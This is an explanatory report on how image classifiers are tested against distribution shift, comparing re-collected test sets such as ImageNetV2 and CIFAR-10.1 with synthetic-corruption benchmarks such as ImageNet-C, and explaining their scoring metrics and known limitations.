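# Testing image classifiers on images from a new source and on synthetic corruptions

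## Background: classifiers, test sets and two kinds of shift

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "whippet", "canoe" or "laptop". Researchers test a classifier by running it on pictures whose correct names they already have and counting how often it returns the correct name. These test pictures usually come from the same collection as the pictures used to build the classifier, so the score measures its accuracy on that collection. People then use the classifier on pictures from other cameras, other websites and later years, or on pictures taken in worse weather.

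Researchers have two ways of measuring how much accuracy a classifier loses when the images change. They can collect new images from another source and leave them unaltered, or they can run a program that adds noise, blur, fog or some other flaw to the old test images. Many papers now do both. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large general-purpose vision model, trains one classifier on a standard dataset and then tests it on re-collected photographs, sketches, deliberately difficult photographs and corrupted images. It reports the results in neighbouring columns of one table, though they measure rather different things.

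### Scores, accuracy and the held-out test set

A program represents a colour picture as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. A classifier uses those numbers to compute a score for every class on its list (its label space) and outputs the class with the highest score. It does this even when the picture fits no class, so a classifier whose list contains only animals and vehicles will label a photograph of a teapot as an animal or a vehicle.

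Papers usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring class is the labelled one. Some also report top-5 accuracy, the share for which the labelled class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes.

Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers so that the labelled class gets the highest score on as many training images as possible. A large network can do well on its training images partly by memorising them, so researchers measure accuracy on a test set of labelled images kept out of training.

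Why should accuracy on the test set predict accuracy on future images? Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the reasoning out. Suppose that some process in the world produces labelled images, each pair of an image $x$ and a correct label $y$ having a certain probability. Call this distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A user wants to know how often the classifier $\hat f$ will be wrong on whatever the process produces:

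$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(\hat f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat f(x)\neq y\big]$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has $\mathcal{D}$. What researchers have is a test set $S$ of images from $\mathcal{D}$, and the share of those that the classifier gets wrong:

$$L_S(\hat f)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x)\neq y\big]$$

If the images in $S$ are drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$ and were not used to build the classifier, its accuracy on $S$ differs from its accuracy on $\mathcal{D}$ only by sampling error. With 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point on either side of the measured accuracy.

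This guarantee applies to any classifier, however it works inside. But it fails if researchers keep choosing between models by their score on $S$, because the choice of classifier then depends on $S$. It also fails if future images come from a distribution other than $\mathcal{D}$, and in that case the argument puts no limit on how far accuracy can fall.

### ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10

Nearly all the evidence on the subject comes from two datasets. The larger is ImageNet-1k, which began as the dataset for an annual competition. Strictly, "ImageNet" refers to a much bigger database, which had more than 14 million images in 21,841 categories by 2014. But according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people who speak of a model trained on ImageNet typically mean the 1,000-class competition dataset of 2012.

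The classes come from WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that they chose the 1,000 concepts so that none is an ancestor of another. For example, because the list includes "whippet", it cannot also include "dog". In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list now has 120 breeds.

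The team collected the images by entering each class name into several web search engines, along with its synonyms, combinations such as "whippet dog", and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare the results with a definition of the class and pick out the images that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, and harder classes such as "Burmese cat" required more votes in agreement than easier ones such as "cat".

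The search query fixed each image's label before anyone looked at the image, a problem that *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out. Workers could accept or reject that label, but nobody asked them what the image showed or whether another of the 1,000 labels would fit it better.

The finished dataset has 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation images, exactly 50 per class. The labels of a further 100,000 test images are not public. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues note in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024) that researchers therefore typically evaluate models on the validation set, and that "validation set" and "test set" usually mean the same 50,000 images in writing about ImageNet. This set was drawn in the same way as the training data and serves as the reference against which researchers compare accuracy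 on any other set. Scores on it are now high. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), for example, reports 89.3% top-1 accuracy for a simple classifier trained on the output of a large, fixed network.

The training and evaluation images were drawn in only roughly the same way. According to Kisel and colleagues, the organisers followed the same procedure for both but collected the evaluation images up to three years later, and the images in some classes differ between the two sets. For example, the training images for "canoe" show mainly canoes, with many kayaks and other boats mixed in, while the validation images show only kayaks.

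CIFAR-10 is far smaller than ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The images come from a larger web collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, and paid students removed the ones that did not fit their class. The test set contains 10,000 images, 1,000 picked at random from each class, and the other 50,000 are for training. Because the training and test images come from a random split of one pool, CIFAR-10 satisfies the sampling assumption better than ImageNet does, but it represents a much narrower range of images.

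### What can change

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is tested on. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found authors using half a dozen names for this idea, from "concept drift" to "fracture points", and proposed a single definition. Shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and testing:

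$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y)\neq P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$$

The joint distribution covers the images $x$, the labels $y$ and the relationship between them. It factors as either $P(y\mid x)\,P(x)$ or $P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$, and the standard types of shift occur when one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

In **covariate shift**, the images change, but the correct label for any given image does not. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but its pixels are very different from those of the training images.

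In **prior probability shift**, also known as label shift, the class frequencies change but the images within each class look as they did before. For example, someone might train a classifier on 1,000 images for each of 1,000 categories and then apply it to people's photographs, in which some categories appear far more often than others.

**Concept shift** is a change in what a label means. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the correct label for a can of cola depends on where the labeller lives.

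These types are harder to tell apart than the examples suggest. If the share of dog pictures in a collection doubles, the overall mix of images changes too, so a change in $P(y)$ normally also changes $P(x)$. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) observes that the choice between the two descriptions depends mostly on what one assumes about cause and effect. With a disease, the direction is fairly clear because the illness produces the symptoms. With photographs, one can argue either way, because the dog produces the pixels but a worker produces the label by looking at them.

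Several things can also change at once. Whether the kayaks in ImageNet's "canoe" class are a change in the images or in the meaning of "canoe" depends on whether one accepts the label. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention such mixed cases only briefly, because they consider them rarer than cases where only one thing changes, and too hard to solve. Mixed cases are probably not rare in image collections, since a new source can easily bring new pictures, new class proportions and slightly different labelling habits together.

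### Natural and synthetic shifts

The statistical types describe what changed, but shifts can also be classified by how the tester produced them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift *natural* if the test set consists only of unmodified images, and *synthetic* if someone has modified existing images specifically to test robustness. Robustness here means how well a model's accuracy holds up under the shift.

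"Natural" is a slightly misleading word, because it means only that nobody altered the image for the test. A pencil sketch of a dog that an artist posted online counts as natural, while a photograph of a dog that a program has restyled as a painting counts as synthetic. The main form of natural shift is source shift, where unmodified test images come from a different place, time or collection procedure. An example is ImageNetV2, a later re-collection of ImageNet's test images. The main form of synthetic shift in this report is synthetic corruption, an artificial flaw such as noise or simulated fog. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted copies of ImageNet's validation images.

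The distinction is still used, though not always strictly. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) labels each of its test sets N or S. It labels the standard test set of CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, N, although a model trained on the CIFAR-100 training images faces no deliberate change of source on that set.

To see how the two kinds of shift differ, suppose that an ImageNet validation image labelled "whippet" shows a slim grey dog standing in profile on a lawn in good light.

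For a synthetic test, a program opens this file and changes its pixels. It might add speckle like that in low-light photos, blur the picture in one direction as if the camera had moved, or draw fog across the lawn. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, chose flaws like these because they are common in ordinary images. Every copy still shows the same dog in the same pose on the same lawn, so the label carries over without a fresh check, unless the fog is too thick for a person to identify the dog. If the classifier outputs "whippet" for the clean copy and "Italian greyhound" for the foggy one, the fog caused the change.

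For a natural test, the tester looks for a different picture of a whippet from another source. The new one might show a brindle dog asleep on a sofa, half under a blanket, photographed from above with a flash. A person has to decide whether the dog is a whippet, and may get it wrong. If the classifier outputs "Italian greyhound", the tester has no clean copy for comparison and can't tell whether the cause is the blanket, the angle, the flash, some combination of them, or a bad label. Taori and colleagues point out that natural variations of this kind have no precise definition, because nobody created them.

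Corrupting a whole test set does not change the class frequencies or, unless the damage is extreme, the meanings of the labels, so it is almost pure covariate shift. With images from a new source, both may change unless the people collecting the images take care to prevent it.

### Deciding whether to trust a model

An animal shelter might use a classifier with a good published score to sort photographs from the public by breed. The classifier will return a breed for every photograph, and that breed may be wrong even when the classifier gives it a high score. The shelter would notice such errors only by checking the dogs. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a paper on detecting them, uses the phrase "silent, confident failures" in its subtitle.

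A classifier can make many errors on images from a new source even when the list of classes stays the same. *Fast and Useful* (2026) reports results for a ResNet-50, a widely used network design, trained on 500 real photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Its top-1 accuracy was 77.1% on its own validation images, 66.1% on ImageNetV2 images of the same classes and 21.1% on sketches of them. The drop from 77.1% to 66.1% means the network made about one and a half times as many mistakes on ImageNetV2, even though those photographs were collected to resemble the originals.

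The shelter could test for blur and bad light almost immediately, since a program can corrupt any labelled photographs it already has. Taori and colleagues call synthetic shifts a good starting point because they are precisely defined and easy to apply to any image. Such a test would show what happens when people's hands shake, but it would not cover sofas, blankets and puppies. To test for those, the shelter would have to collect photographs like the ones the public sends and have someone who knows dogs label them, which is slow and costs money. The corruption test could replace this one only if the classifiers that cope best with corruptions also coped best with a new source, and nothing in how the two tests are built ensures that.

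## Synthetic corruptions and how they are scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich made the standard corruption tests, ImageNet-C and the smaller CIFAR-10-C. For ImageNet-C, they wrote 15 programs that each corrupt an image in a different way, and ran each program at five levels of severity on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This produced 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images.

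| Group | Corruptions | Where similar flaws arise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light, the random arrival of light at the sensor, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, glass panels, a camera moving sideways or towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
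| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting and object colour, stretching of small regions, enlargement of small images, file compression |

The programs add randomness where possible, so no two images get the same fog cloud. The corruptions overlap slightly because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the files as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage.

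CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to the CIFAR-10 test images. Running it takes little compute, but Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in an earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), that results on 32-by-32-pixel images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

The test has a rule against training models on its 15 corruptions. A network can learn to cope with one corruption without getting better at others, and earlier researchers found that training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other blurs. The rule allows training on other distortions. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary photographs and photographs restyled as paintings did better on ImageNet-C than one trained on ordinary photographs alone. Researchers who want to tune a method on corrupted images can use four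 extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). Some papers count these four too, which is why *SwordBench* (2026) gives ImageNet-C 19 corruptions instead of 15. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rule is harder to apply to models trained on pictures from the whole web, because many of those pictures are already blurred or compressed.

### Corruption error and relative corruption error

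Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

A classifier's corruption error is its error rate on a corruption divided by AlexNet's error rate on the same corruption. The division adjusts for some corruptions being much harder than others. AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise but only 56.5% under changes of brightness, so without the division, impulse noise would count for more in the average. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so that AlexNet scores 100 and lower numbers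 are better.

A model can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate on all images, clean ones included. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a second score, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Larger is not Better*, a survey of the field, write it with the brackets that the original leaves out:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

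The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose that the test had only two corruptions, fog and JPEG compression. The published results imply the following errors for AlexNet and ResNet-50, averaged over the five severities:

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 as % of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 43.5% | 23.9% | |
| Error under fog | 81.9% | 54.1% | 66 |
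| Error under JPEG compression | 60.7% | 46.7% | 77 |
| Added error under fog | 38.4 points | 30.2 points | 79 |
| Added error under JPEG compression | 17.2 points | 22.8 points | 133 |

On this small test, ResNet-50's mCE is the average of 66 and 77, about 72, a large improvement on AlexNet's 100. Its relative mCE is the average of 79 and 133, or 106, slightly worse than AlexNet's. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on compressed images, but compression reduces its accuracy more.

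The full test gave nearly the same result. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. In terms of accuracy, AlexNet fell from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to about 39%, so both lost a little over 35 percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the apparent progress came from higher overall accuracy.

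The relative score is also biased, because it favors classifiers that have less accuracy to lose. A classifier that guesses at random has a relative mCE close to zero, because no corruption can make it worse. AlexNet had only 56.5 points of accuracy to lose, against 76.1 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on all 15 corruptions, even though its relative mCE was higher, at 105.

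DenseNet-121, a network with more connections between its layers, was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% error against 23.9%) but more robust to corruptions, with a better mCE (73.4 against 76.7) and a better relative mCE (92.8). Running a noise-removal program on every image before classifying it raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 82.1, a harm that a test using only noisy images could have missed. Hendrycks and Dietterich suspect that the program removed fine detail from images that had no noise, which cancelled any gain on the noisy ones.

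### Differences from a source-shift test

A corruption test has several practical advantages because the tester creates the shift. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes the test as a causal model with only three inputs: the type of corruption, its severity and the clean image. If the tester holds two of these fixed and changes the third, any change in the classifier's answer comes from the third. With photographs from a new source, the possible causes of a change are not limited to a short list like this.

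Every corrupted image also has a clean original to compare it with, whereas a test on images from a new source needs another baseline. ImageNet-R, for example, contains 30,000 paintings, embroideries, sketches and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, and these have no matching photographs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used ordinary validation photographs of the same 200 classes as the baseline. It also had to restrict the models' answers to those classes, which is unnecessary in a corruption test because the original label space still applies.

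The tester can also adjust the strength of a corruption, and the procedure takes little time or equipment. For *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025) produced 20 blurred copies of the ImageNet validation set, a million images in all, in about two hours on one computer with a consumer graphics card.

Corrupting images adds no new content. The 3.75 million files of ImageNet-C show the same 50,000 scenes as the original validation images, with the same objects, poses, backgrounds and viewpoints. If the validation images of a class leave out some variety of the object, its 3,750 corrupted images leave it out too. Any wrong label is also copied to all 75 corrupted versions of its image.

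Synthetic corruptions also don't change how people take photographs. In real fog, a photographer may stand closer to the object, use a flash or choose a different subject, while simulated fog keeps the composition of a photo taken on a sunny day. Testers can partly make up for this by corrupting images from a new source, as *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) does by applying the 15 corruptions to ImageNetV2. The new objects and scenes in that test still come from ImageNetV2, which someone first had to collect and label.

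### Cases at the edge of the definition

Style transfer, in which a program redraws a photograph as a cartoon or a pencil drawing, meets the definition of a synthetic corruption. But Wang and colleagues group images by how they look, so they list ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing, two sets of program-converted ImageNet images, under "rendition" with the human-made art of ImageNet-R. How the images were made matters more for interpreting a score because, unlike an artist's painting, a converted photograph has a clean original to compare it with and keeps that original's composition.

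Very high severities can also make the object disappear. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts common corruptions as "safe", meaning they preserve the true label, but this is doubtful at the highest severities. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object.

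Human accuracy gives some idea of where the limit lies. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed corrupted pictures to 7,718 online participants for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose one of 16 broad classes. They rated each picture from 0 (no loss of visual information) to 1 (complete loss). Accuracy fell slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point, which was about 0.8 for noise.

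But three of the 21 networks in the study were more accurate than people on images with Gaussian noise above about 0.85, so an image in which people see nothing may still contain information about its class. The original label still has meaning for such an image, but a mistake on it is no longer evidence that the model is worse than a person at recognizing images.

A photograph that was blurred when it was taken is a natural image, even if it looks like a synthetically corrupted one. Real Blurry Images collects such photographs. They have no clean versions for comparison, and the blur may coincide with poor light or a moving subject. Accuracy under synthetic corruptions can still be a fair guide to accuracy under real ones of the same kind. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared models' accuracy under synthetic corruptions with their accuracy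 on real street scenes in bad conditions, and found correlations between 0.69 and 0.86. Those models labelled every pixel, so the result may not hold for classifiers that give one label to a whole image.

ImageNet-ES is harder to classify. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced this set of 202,000 photographs, made by displaying 2,000 existing images on a monitor and photographing them with a real camera under different lighting and camera settings. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a follow-up set in which the camera photographed printed copies under six kinds of lighting. The noise and exposure errors in both sets are real, but the tester chose the settings, and the scenes come from existing images. In practice, these sets have nearly all the strengths and weaknesses of a corruption test, although no program altered the pictures.

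### Images from a generative model

An image generator can create snow that lies on the object and the ground, while a program that draws flakes over a finished photograph cannot. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from text descriptions, to build a test with 14 shifts. Eight are changes of style, such as cartoon, tattoo and plush toy, and the other six are heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm.

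They first taught the generator a new "word" for each class from ImageNet photographs, because its ordinary pictures look different from ImageNet's. With this step, a ResNet-50 classified 74% of the unshifted pictures correctly, compared with 68% without it. They then trained a small set of additional numbers, called a LoRA adapter, for every combination of class and shift. Adding the adapter's numbers $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ to the generator's own numbers $\theta$ produces the shift, and a scale $s$ controls its strength:

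$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in steps, and the early steps determine the layout of the picture. Dünkel and colleagues used the adapter only in the last 75% of the steps, so a picture with $s=0$ and its snowy version have roughly the same layout.

A shift that is too strong can turn the object into something else, so an automatic filter ran four checks on each image. The checks compared the image with text descriptions of its class and with the unshifted version, and the filter removed the image if it failed two of them. People then inspected a sample and found that about 1% of the images did not show the intended class. The final set has 192,168 images of 100 classes, at five severities plus the unshifted version.

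Because the strength $s$ is continuous, Dünkel and colleagues could also record a model's failure point, the smallest $s$ at which it misclassifies a given picture. Failures increased gradually with the strength of the snow, but for the cartoon style most occurred around $s=1.5$, possibly because classifiers began to predict "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. That prediction is not obviously wrong for a cartoon of a dog, so the labels may account for some of the measured failures.

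The study tested more than 40 classifiers, and their ranking sometimes depended on the severity of the shift. For example, in the painting style, a standard vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) did best under a weak shift but fell behind under a strong one. Averaging over severities hides such reversals. Training also made a large difference. Among transformers of the same size and design, one trained on ImageNet only with labels had an average relative corruption error of 0.926, where AlexNet scores 1. Another, first trained on the same images without their labels, scored 0.636.

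Dünkel and colleagues tested how realistic the generated weather was by comparing it with real photographs from OOD-CV, a dataset with separate labels for different weather conditions. A ResNet-50's accuracy on the generated images stayed at about 95% up to $s=1.5$ and then declined, but it never fell as low as on the real photographs. They suggest that accuracy was lower on the real photographs because those also differ in quality, size and noise. The generated weather might also simply be easier to see through, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

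CNS-Bench uses generated images, which are neither altered copies of test photographs nor new photographs, so it does not fit neatly under either kind of shift. Each image has an unshifted counterpart, and the strength of the shift can be adjusted. However, someone has to check the labels, and the cause of a drop in accuracy is known less exactly than with a blur program. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that when the generator adds snow, for example, it may change other things too, and that classifiers may react to the images being artificial.

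### Extensions and criticisms

Researchers have added many corruptions to the original 15. ImageNet-C̄ has ten that look as different as possible from the original ones, and ImageNet-3DCC uses estimated scene depth to make fog thicker with distance and blur more realistic. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adds six sensor and transmission faults, including dead pixels. *TESTNAV* (2026) objects that ImageNet-C cannot measure how corruptions interact because it applies them one at a time. A photograph taken at dusk from a moving car, for example, is likely to be both dark and blurred. An earlier set, Continuously Changing Corruptions, combines corruptions in pairs.

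Other criticism concerns the severity levels. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, applied the ImageNet-C programs to photographs from another dataset and measured how much each image changed. The change did not increase evenly with severity, and sometimes it decreased. By a standard pixel-by-pixel measure, elastic transformation changed the images less at severity 3 than at severity 1, and frost at severity 1 changed them more than JPEG compression at severity 5. Such measures do not show how hard an image is to recognise, since brightening a picture changes every pixel and may hide nothing. Still, a given severity level clearly does not denote a fixed amount of damage.

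Dividing by AlexNet's errors corrects for differences between corruptions, but not for the choice of severity levels within one corruption. Shen and colleagues examined nine ImageNet-C corruptions and found that the five levels covered only 33% to 59% of the range of visible change. The levels for Gaussian noise included almost no mild cases. When they tested the full range, two versions of ResNet-50 swapped places in the ranking.

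Becker and colleagues also propose a new way to group corruptions. ImageNet-C names some groups for their cause, such as "weather", and others for their appearance, such as "blur". The new taxonomy labels each corruption by its appearance and by the stage at which it arises: the environment, the lens and sensor, the processing of the image, or its transmission. Poor focus, camera movement and smoothing by the camera's software can all look like blur, but they arise at different stages and have different patterns. So far they have tested the taxonomy on models that locate objects, not on classifiers. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) applies a similar idea by adding corruptions to the raw sensor data before software turns that data into a finished picture.

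ImageNet-C imitates poor focus by spreading each point of light into an even disc, but real lenses also smear light in particular directions and leave coloured fringes. Müller and colleagues built OpticsBench, which simulates four basic types of lens error, with the amount of blur matched to ImageNet-C's. Across 13 networks, average accuracy fell from 76.6% on clean images to 42.7%. The researchers also made a second set from the designs of 100 real lenses.

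The order of the models changed too. Müller and colleagues ranked the 50 best networks by accuracy under ImageNet-C's defocus blur, and again under each lens error. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It would probably be higher if the comparison had included weak networks, because small differences in accuracy can reorder 50 good ones. But people use such rankings to choose among good networks, and here changing the type of blur was enough to reorder them.

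## Rebuilding a test set from the same source

A source shift can be very small. For example, someone can collect new photographs of the same classes from the website that supplied the old test images, following the old instructions for choosing and labelling them. If a classifier's published accuracy predicts its accuracy on future images, it should score about as well on the new images as on the old ones. Recht and colleagues built new test sets this way for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and every model they tried did worse on the new images.

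### Building CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10.1, the new test set for CIFAR-10, comes from 80 Million Tiny Images, the same web collection as the original. The makers of that collection typed about 75,000 nouns into search engines and filed the pictures they found under the noun they had searched for. The CIFAR-10 team left some pictures unused under each of its nouns, so CIFAR-10.1 could draw from those.

Recht and colleagues first worked out which noun each CIFAR-10 image came from. This was easy because every image has an exact copy in the larger collection. The most common noun in the "airplane" class is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of ordinary airliners would have been a different test. They took the 25 most common nouns in each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and collected new images in the same proportions.

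Two of the researchers then repeated the original labelling process. One took the role of the paid students, looking through the existing CIFAR-10 images for each noun and then picking suitable new ones, about 9,000 in total. The other checked these and removed any that were unclear or broke the original labelling rules. They drew about 2,000 images from the rest, leaving out near-copies of anything in the old training or test set. They kept the set small because the original team might have taken the clearest pictures first, and a larger set would have had to include more doubtful ones. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete, so that the models' results could not influence the choice of images.

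### Building ImageNetV2

For ImageNet, the team modeled the new test set on the validation set. The validation images come almost entirely from the photo-sharing website Flickr, while the training images come from several search engines.

They searched Flickr for the WordNet synonyms of each class and downloaded up to 100 photographs per class, or more where a class ran short. Most of the photographs date from the year after the release of the 2012 competition data, because ImageNet might already contain most of the good ones from earlier years. They sorted the search results by upload date rather than by Flickr's "relevance" ordering, which may rely on a model trained on ImageNet and would then favour pictures that such models recognise. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

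Workers on Mechanical Turk then voted on the candidates, as others had for the original ImageNet. Each worker saw grids of 48 images for one class, and at least ten workers judged each image. An image's **selection frequency** is the share of workers who select it as showing its intended class. Every grid also included at least six old validation images in random positions, so the team could measure selection frequencies for old and new images with the same workers.

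Selection frequencies vary a lot between classes. Old images of "African elephant" tend to score between 0.8 and 1. Those of "nail" score much lower, because workers often thought the class meant fingernails rather than metal fasteners. The team therefore sorted each class's old images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images for that class in the same proportions. For example, if half of a class's old images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, five of its ten new images came from that range.

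Finally, they compared every chosen image with old ones from the same class and replaced mistakes, near-copies and pictures that seemed out of place. At one stage, about half of the "great white shark" images showed museum models or statues, a larger share than in the old set, so they swapped some of them for live sharks. The review took 33 rounds. The finished set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old validation images. By that measure, the new images were slightly easier.

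### Accuracy on the new images

The team tested models from about a decade of research, including some methods older than deep networks. Top-1 accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (the best model) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
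| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (the best model) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

These losses are large by the field's standards. The top-5 accuracy of the best ImageNet model of 2018 fell from 96% on the old images to 90% on the new ones, close to the 89% that the winner of the 2013 competition scored on the old images.

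The order of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, no model moved by more than four places out of 34, and some of those moves are probably chance, since a set of 2,000 images leaves a margin of about one point. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one. For CIFAR-10 it is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.69\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-72.7\%$$

and for ImageNet

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-20.2\%$$

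The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. A slope above 1 means that models with higher accuracy on the old images lose less accuracy on the new ones. For example, an ImageNet model that is ten points ahead of another on the old images is about eleven points ahead on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues conclude that robustness improves with accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, part of the steep slope arises because accuracy is capped at 100%. In relative terms, the best model held up worse than the weakest, since its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's about doubled, from 16.7% to 32.1%.

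### Three possible sources of the drop

Call the old test set $S$ and the distribution behind it $\mathcal{D}$, and the new ones $S'$ and $\mathcal{D}'$. The paper splits the difference between a model's two error rates into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

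Because $L$ counts errors, a drop in accuracy makes the left side negative. For ResNet-152 it is 21.7% minus 33.0%, or −11.3 points.

The generalization gap is sampling error. The new set might, by chance, contain more hard images than usual. Sampling error cannot explain the drop on ImageNet, because with 10,000 images even a 99.99% confidence interval extends only two percentage points either way.

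The adaptivity gap is the effect of overfitting to the old test set. Researchers have spent years choosing models by their scores on it, and may have kept some that merely happen to suit those images. Newer models have gone through more of this selection than older ones. If this selection explained much of their progress, accuracy on new images would level off as accuracy on the old ones kept rising, and a plot of new accuracy against old would have a slope below 1. The slopes are above 1 on both datasets, so newer models keep their full lead over older ones on images that nobody could have tuned them for.

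The slope cannot reveal overfitting that inflates every model's old score by about the same amount. If tuning had raised all the old scores by four points, from AlexNet's onwards, the whole line would be lower but just as steep. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, and think that ruling it out would probably require images from the original collection that someone had kept hidden for years. They know of no such images.

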